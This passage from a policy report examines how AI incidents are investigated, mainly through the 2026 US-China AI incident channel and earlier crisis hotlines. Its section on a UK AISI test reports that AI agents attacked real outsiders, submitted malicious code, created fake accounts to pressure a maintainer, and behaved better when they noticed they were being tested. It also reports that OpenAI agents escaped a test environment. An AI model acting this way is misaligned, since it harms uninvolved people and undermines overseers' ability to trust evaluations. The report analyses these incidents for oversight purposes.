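The Panel's independence also came into question. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation does not show that any finding in the brief is wrong, but a neutral investigator needs to publish its members' interests and its recusal rules before it takes a case, because disclosures made later look like concessions. A standing right to question the companies and read the transcripts would have helped the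 Panel more than any rule about interests, because it could have checked the researchers' account instead of repeating it.

### The British institute's test

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began to act against real people and organisations. Their task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

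AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of their test environment. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Out-Law adds that nobody had explicitly told AISI's agents what they were not allowed to do online. The news from OpenAI had been public for days, so a faster warning would not have helped unless AISI had also changed its tests in response.

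AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute began to investigate within an hour. On 4 August, AISI reported that ten of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions against outsiders. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) counts 19 such actions, of which AISI attributed 17 to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says AISI brought in two British cybersecurity bodies, the software platform GitHub, the developers and CAISI, the American institute. If the comment is right, the British government promptly told the American government about an AI incident, though the two are close allies and their institutes already worked together.

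AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation on 23 October. AISI had the records of its own test and could repeat it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulated copies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

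Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the test. It covered the attack on the software project in most detail and discussed the other eight runs separately. As the developer, Anthropic also had the model's weights and training history, which an outside institute would not normally see.

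Anthropic and AISI agree on the main facts and on their seriousness. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI had admitted that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". They describe the consequences differently. AISI found no real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, since a maintainer who has to fend off fake accounts loses time even if the code is never accepted.

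Newer Claude models attacked less often in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. AISI observed that the newer models more often said they were in a test, so their good behaviour there is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic has to defend its product and AISI its test, so neither is well placed to settle the question.

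The obvious weakness of AISI's investigation is that AISI was investigating its own test. An institute that has run a careless test has a reason to concentrate on the model, and AISI's October work was about the model. In its favour, AISI had already published an account of its own choices within a week of discovering the incident, which is faster than most accident boards manage. It could easily have improved on this arrangement by asking another member of the international network of institutes to review the test's design and repeat the simulations, since the network had already practised running the same tests in several countries. A rule that the organisation running a test never leads the inquiry into it would have made outside review automatic.

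Anthropic's search for other incidents shows that preparing for an outside review can uncover cases a company's own search missed. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR's review. Those transcripts included a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

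That kind of scrutiny remains voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released its next model in September and, for the first time, did not give it to AISI to test. The release shows that a developer can stop cooperating with an institute that is still investigating one of its models, though the timing does not prove that the July incident was the reason for Anthropic's decision.

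### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching software flaws. Organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and such repairs can cause failures.

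These statements came within weeks, far sooner than the Iberian blackout panel's report. But they came from the organisations whose systems had failed and from their government. Investigators can also report "no evidence" whether they have looked thoroughly or barely started. On 18 July, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have said it had no evidence that its models were involved in the Hugging Face breach.

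A cluster like this is also less suspicious than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States averages one outage of this size a week, each independent of the others. The chance of five or more in a particular week is then about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. Coincidence is therefore a reasonable explanation, and so is a shared cause such as hurried patching, which would link some of the failures without any attacker.

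An agreed procedure might have required each operator to report the same information: when the failure began, what the operator had changed in the preceding days, whether AI agents had access to the system, which records it had checked and how confident it was. One body could then have compared the answers. The conclusion would probably have been the same, but other governments would have had a reason to believe it. This would matter if an outage spread abroad, because a foreign ministry has little reason to trust a company's statement about itself.

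### How far the lessons carry to rivals

None of these events set the United States against China. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both based in America, one was a customer of the other, and the victim's chief executive publicly assumed good faith. AISI was investigating a model from an allied country with the developer's help. A laboratory in either the United States or China would be unlikely to give researchers from the other country six days with its transcripts.

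A comparison of credentials like the one on 20 July would work better between rivals, because it requires little trust. Each side could send only the digital fingerprints of the credentials it had found, and a match would reveal nothing about the rest. Such credentials are usually long random strings that would almost never match by chance, so a match would show that both sides were looking at traces of the same operation, but not who had ordered it. A third party could also have planted the credentials.

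OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents also affects what a rival should infer from silence. In the earlier example, country A began with a 30% belief that B had caused the blackout deliberately. A guilty B would call with probability 0.6 and an innocent B with probability 0.8, so if B did not call, A's belief would rise to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14), or about 46%. Now suppose that an innocent B has only a 50% chance of noticing by the first night that its company's agents were involved. Its probability of calling falls to 0.4, and silence lowers A's belief to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42), or about 22%.

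A prompt call from B would raise A's belief that B is guilty to about 39%, because a guilty B always knows what it has done. A would then have a perverse reason to distrust a government for calling promptly. A could reduce the problem by first sending B the evidence and asking it to check, so that an innocent B would have something to look for.

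## The incident channel agreed by the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for sending each other such evidence. They had held official talks on AI only occasionally since 2024. By 5 December neither government seemed to have announced that the line was working, and neither had published rules for using it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

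Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva for the first such talks on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). The American side called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side described them in almost the same way (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). That August, during talks with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, the two governments agreed to hold a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it did not take place before Biden left office.

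Biden and Xi made one substantive commitment, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the decision to launch, but does not clearly cover the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and the two countries should identify red lines that both can accept. The Lima statement also gave neither government a way to tell the other that a military AI system had gone wrong.

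Official talks devoted to AI then stopped for more than a year. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. They signed nothing on the subject (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

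In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments in July to keep the dialogue modest. They recommended exchanging technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and keeping export controls off the agenda. They also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva meeting as one reason.

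### The American proposal of 20 September

The autumn talks covered both AI and trade, although Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had expected them to be the first of Trump's second term to deal exclusively with AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at a bank's headquarters in Manhattan.

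Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty. Greer said export controls on AI chips were excluded, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them. The American side had also reportedly planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

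Chinese officials did not publicly accept or reject the idea at first. Li confirmed only that AI had come up. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The two sides agreed to meet again to discuss AI but did not set a date.

Trump was meanwhile telling the public that he did not want AI guardrails, a contrast that Roytburg (2026) noted during the summit in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An alert line was probably easier for Trump to accept than a guardrail because it does not require American companies to slow down.

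On the afternoon of 25 September, the summit still seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described it that way. The White House published its fact sheet at about 11:30 that night, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list of results less than seven hours later.

### The two texts of September

The American passage on AI is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese passage is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Each passage is about 45 words long in English, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

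| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
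| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Duty to notify | None | None |
| Investigation | None | None |

The two texts make the same commitments in substance, though an October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first. The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, but neither text describes the channel that way, which the two countries had only agreed to establish.

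"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term. But the English texts from China's foreign ministry use "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

This disagreement is mostly harmless because each government knows what the other means. But in most technical writing, as in the UN Advisory Body's usage, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people. An official on night duty who took "SI incident" literally might decide that a fault in a power company's agents did not qualify. The governments could avoid this problem, and the need to agree on a name for the technology, by listing the events that call for an alert, as Gomez and colleagues did with their immediate triggers.

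A larger change happened between 20 and 25 September. Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other, and had suggested a vague threshold. The published texts include neither. The governments agreed to have a line without committing to use it. A government that kept quiet after a cross-border blackout would not be breaking a promise, so its rival could learn little from the silence.

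Within hours, Berkowitz (2026) noted the same gap in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writing that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. Both assessments seem fair, since the texts commit the two governments to very little but give officials in each capital an instruction from their own president to build something.

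The Chinese list also contains a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not specify which line would carry an AI incident involving armed forces. The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026 could have been reported on either line, and with aircraft already in the air, officers would have had no time to work out which to use.

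### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to his prepared remarks, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

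The exchange on testing could also prepare the two countries to reproduce an incident together, as the AI safety institutes' joint tests do for their members. Bessent did not present the exchange as preparation for this.

Bessent was still describing a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported the next day that the countries planned to establish the channel, and 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, reported that Bessent hoped to build it with China. Phoenix called it a channel for notifying each other of *risks*, but this was a paraphrase of an American speech, and China's foreign ministry had written "incidents". A channel for risks would be wider, since it would also cover a stolen model that had not yet hurt anyone.

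According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that each government should have a quick way to warn the other when a serious incident involves one of its own models. This is difficult to apply to the many Chinese models that anyone can download. Hugging Face, for example, ran one on its own computers to investigate the July breach. If an American company's copy of such a model attacked a bank in Shanghai, the model would be Chinese, but the computers, the logs and the person who gave the instructions would be in the United States. The Chinese developer might not know about the attack, and each government could reasonably wait for the other to give the warning.

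A better rule would have the government of the country where the computers are make the first call, because the company running them has the logs and can switch them off. The developer's government could then help with technical questions. For a model that runs only on its developer's own servers, the same government would usually make the first call under this rule as under Bessent's.

His description also covers only warnings that a government volunteers. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until it compared evidence with the victim, and a government in the same position could not warn of something it had not noticed. In such cases, the victim's government would need to be able to use the channel to ask a question. The speech and the September texts neither provide for this nor rule it out.

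### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Public accounts of the meeting focused on human control of AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Xinhua's report, 19 November |
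| Human control | Both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Military use | Central to the agreement | No mention |
| AI safety more broadly | "Other safeguards", without details | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Incident channel | No mention | No mention |
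| A session of the AI dialogue | No mention | No mention |

The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's announces an agreement on human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he ranked the agreement among the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control only as something Xi called for.

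Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways. At one point he said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions", and at another he described the rule as concerning only a "major military operation". The first would go far beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, while the second could let AI act alone in smaller operations. The two governments have not published a text that would show which is right. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal on safety management, but the article is weak evidence that one exists, because neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned one in these accounts.

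A rule about human involvement does not replace an incident channel. People were involved throughout the near miss with the cargo ship. If nobody had reread the chatbot's report and special forces had boarded the ship, the operation would have complied with the Shenzhen principle, but Beijing would still have needed an explanation.

The tone around the meeting was friendly, but the two governments did not resolve their dispute over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. In his interview, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, people were using in cyberattacks. He may have had good evidence, but this was a public accusation from the official who had proposed the channel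 for private warnings, and Chinese officials may wonder how he would use what they told him.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel opened

No public statement up to 5 December seems to confirm that the dialogue held a separate session in November, although both governments had named the month in advance. The session was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. The leaders discussed AI two days later, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met in Shenzhen without announcing it.

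Neither the United States nor China seems to have announced a contact, a test message or an opening date for the channel. It was probably not yet operating, although the two governments could have set up a basic line without announcing it.

Ten weeks had passed since the agreement, which is not long for these talks. The first meetings came six months after the leaders' agreement of November 2023 and four months after their agreement of May 2026. But in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union opened their first hotline only about ten weeks after signing a memorandum that specified the equipment and the route. The American and Chinese governments have not published anything so specific.

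### What the two governments have left unsaid

Older arrangements answered most of the questions that remain open about the channel.

| Question | Public record on the US-China channel | An older answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which events call for an alert? | "Serious" incidents, in Bessent's speech | WHO: two positive answers to four questions |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | Nuclear convention: a contact point available at all times |
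| How soon must the alert go out? | "Prompt" warnings, without a deadline | WHO: 24 hours after the assessment |
| What must it disclose? | Nothing | Nuclear convention: time, place, nature, and assumed or established cause |
| Can one side ask about an event the other has not reported? | Nothing | WHO: it can ask a state to verify outside reports |
| Must the other side reply? | Nothing | WHO: a first reply within 24 hours of such a request |
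| What follows an alert? | Nothing | Annex 13: an investigation in which other states concerned take part |

The two governments may have settled some of these points in private, and they have good reason to keep telephone numbers and staffing secret. A secret threshold would work less well, because companies will usually be the first to know about an incident and cannot quickly report the right events without knowing which ones their government wants to hear about.

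Deciding who should staff the channel is hard because economic officials have led the 2026 talks on both sides. The Treasury has some claim to run the American end, since the executive order of June 2026 gave it a leading role in the voluntary scheme for examining models before release. But a power company would not report a blackout to a finance ministry, and China has not named its contact.

Chinese officials might be better informed than American officials on the first night of an incident. Chinese operators have hours to report a serious network incident, while a Californian developer usually has days, and the state office that receives the developer's report need not tell the federal government. If Chinese officials called about an American model, the American who answered might learn of the incident from the call. Both governments would need to connect the channel to whoever receives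 company reports, and the public record does not show that either has done so.

None of the documents from September to November provides for a joint investigation, a right to request evidence, a duty to preserve logs or a list of investigators acceptable to both sides. The dialogue could take up these subjects, since "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include them, but its published purpose is to exchange views. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could include rules for the channel, but Xinhua's report does not give its contents or a date.

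Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The subjects reported so far are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that the two leaders extended by two months in September. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the unfinished tariff deal and the new chip restrictions among the strains on the relationship. Neither government seems to have put the incident channel on the public agenda for Miami.

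## Whether the United States and China could investigate an AI incident together

The incident channel is the latest of several emergency lines between Washington and Beijing. The equipment on the older lines usually worked, but in several crises Chinese leaders or officers declined to talk. For a joint investigation, a government would also have to send an alert, answer the other side's questions, share its companies' logs, and finally admit investigators it does not control. Each step reveals more than the one before and is harder to undo.

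### What happened on earlier crisis lines

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China detained the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

China announced the collision about 13 hours afterwards and blamed the American plane, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). About five hours later, Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, told reporters that the fighter had "bumped into" the EP-3. American officials first saw the crew about 63 hours after the collision. So both governments had committed themselves to a cause within a day, and the American government did so before it could interview its own witnesses.

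A hotline between the two capitals already existed, but calls on it went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Michael Green, who worked on Asia for President George W. Bush, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, told The Wire China that the foreign ministry was not accepting the embassy's calls on the first day. Senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their counterparts on 5 April, according to the second part of The Wire China's oral history. The turning point appears to have been a letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell to Vice Premier Qian Qichen, whom Powell had just met in Washington.

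The American and Chinese militaries agreed in 2008 to set up a phone line, the Defense Telephone Link. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The United States said the balloon was for spying, while China said it was for weather research. CNN (2023) reported that the Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. A Chinese military spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The United States had also cut back contact that week by cancelling its secretary of state's visit to China.

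The defence hotline can be slow. One side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although they can also talk immediately, according to AP (2023). David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese officials answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but if the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and did not call back.

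Scheduled talks have done better. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both countries meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended the talks in 2022 over American contacts with Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. The two sides met twice in 2026. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the May session in Honolulu as a discussion "between operators" about unsafe encounters. Li and Sun (2026) report in *2026年度中美海上军事安全磋商机制会议举行* that the November session in Shanghai reviewed a year of encounters under the agreed rules of behaviour and set topics for 2027.

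| | 2001 collision | 2023 balloon | Maritime talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a line exist? | Yes, a hotline between the capitals | Yes, the defence link | Yes, regular meetings since the 1998 agreement |
| Did the two sides use it? | American calls went unanswered, and a letter worked better | China refused the call | Yes, except from 2022 to 2024 |
| What the United States feared | Losing its crew and the secrets on the plane | Escalation through misunderstanding | Dangerous interceptions of its ships and planes |
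| What China feared | More surveillance flights along its coast | Helping Washington avoid the consequences of the shootdown | Appearing to accept American patrols |

Most accounts of the unanswered calls come from American officials, who had reasons to portray their own side as more willing to talk. All of the calls concerned military action in which China believed it had been wronged, and an accident at a private company might be easier to discuss. Still, officers who could discuss past near-collisions politely at a planned meeting often had no permission to discuss a new one by telephone, and talks about an AI incident would begin with a similar unplanned call.

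### Sending an alert

An alert about a company's malfunction is probably achievable. The sender gives up little by issuing one, and both presidents have told their officials to build the line. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the mechanism does not require strategic trust because it starts from vulnerabilities the two countries share. He wanted designated contacts, a protocol for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that such a mechanism was easily achievable but doubted the two sides would use it effectively.

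Some American sceptics also accept this step. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends crisis channels but warns against signing anything binding. Its main precedent for that warning is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale. R Street argues that cheating on an AI agreement would be just as hard to detect, because compliant and non-compliant research programmes would look the same from outside. This is a serious objection to limits on AI development, but it has little force against an alert line, because an alert line imposes no limits.

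Chinese officials, by contrast, see American hotlines as a way for Washington to talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation, according to AP. Green thinks China's military does not want to make it easier for the United States to patrol the South China Sea. This position has some logic, because the United States may do more close surveillance if a telephone line makes it less dangerous. Beijing could similarly worry that an AI alert line would make American companies or agencies more willing to run risky tests, because a quick call would limit the damage if agents escaped.

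*China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that after the May 2026 session of the maritime talks, the Chinese navy said that communication helped to prevent miscalculation and, in the same statement, condemned American "close-in reconnaissance". China can evidently discuss safer encounters without approving of what brings the ships together. The rules for the AI channel could likewise state that an alert neither excuses the conduct that caused the incident nor prevents the other side from objecting to it.

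Exercises before a crisis would also help, as long as they were uncomfortable for the officials taking part. A test call shows only that officials can answer it. A more useful exercise would simulate an American laboratory's AI agents damaging a Chinese hospital network, and the American duty officer would have to send a warning while Chinese players demanded an apology. The two sides could then swap roles.

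China may also want the line for its own reasons. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that President Xi Jinping has recently drawn attention to "technological loss of control". Elmgren and Koh would restrict the line to dangers that both countries face, such as malfunctions, theft by criminals and misuse by non-state groups, which makes an alert easier to send. But nobody may know at first whether an incident is one of these shared dangers, so the restriction should apply to what the sender believes at the time.

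### Answering questions

The next step is harder because the government receiving the warning chooses what to ask about. B might be willing to warn A that its agents had malfunctioned, but much less willing to say whether B's security service had ever had access to them.

Leaders also have their own reasons to accuse a rival early. Within three days of the 2001 collision, Jiang demanded that the United States accept full responsibility, and the Congressional Research Service lists domestic politics and nationalist opinion among the possible explanations for Beijing's hard line. Once a president has named a culprit, an official who supplies facts that point to someone else contradicts the president. Victor Cha, a scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Christian Science Monitor that Chinese officers try to avoid blame for mistakes and are reluctant to bring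 bad news to their leaders. A Hoover Institution paper raises the question of whether the Chinese military lied to its political leaders about Wang Wei's flying, but calls it perhaps unanswerable. If the military did lie, the leaders demanding an apology may have believed that the American pilot was at fault.

Contacts below the political level are the best available remedy. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the American AI safety institute. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of AI models before their release. They expect that the Cyberspace Administration could pass messages to technical staff without first referring them to political leaders. This seems optimistic given the history of the defence link. Duty officers would probably need a written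 list of questions that they could answer without asking anyone. Besides the basic facts that belong in any warning, the list could cover whether other customers' systems might have the same fault and whether the company had preserved its logs.

None of these requires an opinion about who was responsible. They could also let a minister say on television that the two governments are in contact and do not yet know the cause.

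Companies and officials may fear that honest answers will lead to sanctions. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Washington proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, Lim and Kok report. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. A Chinese developer that admitted a dangerous flaw in its model could reasonably expect American agencies to cite the admission in their next accusation. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentions an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. No AI alert is publicly known to have been sent, so there is no public evidence of whether one would lead to sanctions.

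No-blame terms could reduce this fear. Wei and Heim found that the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports, and the threat of sanctions probably does too. The two governments could agree not to publish the answers or cite them in sanctions decisions, export controls or court cases. They could still act on evidence they had obtained elsewhere. The promise would have limits, because officials cannot forget what they have read and an American president cannot bind Congress. But a breach would be visible if a sanctions notice quoted something only the other government had known. These terms therefore seem enough to make answers feasible about the state of the system, but not about motives or government involvement.

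### Sharing logs

Even friendly governments hesitate to share this kind of evidence. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expected institutes to withhold details of a model's architecture and methods for drawing out its abilities, in case a rival used them to build stronger systems. They also warned that companies might stop volunteering access if institutes shared test results more widely. Results about cyberattacks also raise national security concerns.

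Logs from a failed grid could expose cyber operations as well as trade secrets. If A's intelligence service had been spying on B's company, B would discover it if A's questions about the logs were too well informed. B might also have hackers in A's grid who were unrelated to the blackout, just as the trojans in Mumbai were unrelated to the blackout there. Each government would want to remove traces of these operations from what it shared, and would distrust the other's deletions.

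The American accusations of model theft make logs especially sensitive. They concern distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and logs consist largely of a model's inputs and outputs. An American company that believes Chinese competitors are already harvesting its model's answers will not want to send them a large file of those answers. But investigators would usually need only a few hours of records, which is far too little to copy a model's general abilities. They could also read the records under supervision instead of taking copies.

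Export controls are more of a political problem than a technical one. The US government has kept them off the agenda of the AI talks, and Kimmel thinks they should stay in the economic channels where the two sides already discuss them. This keeps investigators out of a dispute they could not settle. A joint investigation could still be halted if either government retaliated against new chip restrictions by suspending all AI contacts, much as China suspended military talks over Taiwan.

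The best argument for sharing logs anyway is that both countries are exposed to the same accidents and the same criminals. A gang that hijacks an American company's agents with a hidden instruction could try the same trick on a Chinese company's agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for talks confined to extreme risks, and notes that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results for such risks similar to Anthropic's. If both sides' models fail in similar ways, each country could learn from the other's incidents. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the two governments should define urgent safety concerns and share research.

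People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate the value and feasibility of twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The survey covered only thirteen people, drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, but the difference between the groups is worth taking seriously because the former officials had watched previous dialogues fail.

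Of those two topics, fixing open-source software is closer to sharing logs, because it means telling a rival about a weakness in software that both countries run, so it could be a sensible place to start. Sharing full logs of an incident that one government blames on the other seems unrealistic for now. After a year or two of successful alerts, the two countries might be able to show named engineers a few hours of records about an attack by criminals.

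### Admitting investigators

In 2001 the EP-3 aircraft contained both evidence and secrets. Blair declared that it had sovereign immunity and that China could not board or keep it, while Beijing claimed a right to inspect it. The crew had thrown documents into the sea and destroyed some of their equipment, but an American military report later judged it "highly probable" that China had obtained classified information, according to an article posted by the National Security Archive. An AI developer's servers pose the same problem. The machine that holds the record of an incident may also hold the model's weights and other customers' data, which its owner cannot simply discard before an inspection.

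National investigators from either country are therefore very unlikely to enter the other's data centres. China's refusal to allow audits of Wuhan's laboratories in 2021 supports this, and the United States would probably be no more willing to admit Chinese engineers to OpenAI or Anthropic. R Street's argument about hidden violations also becomes much stronger at this step, because visitors could confirm what they had been shown without knowing what was in other buildings.

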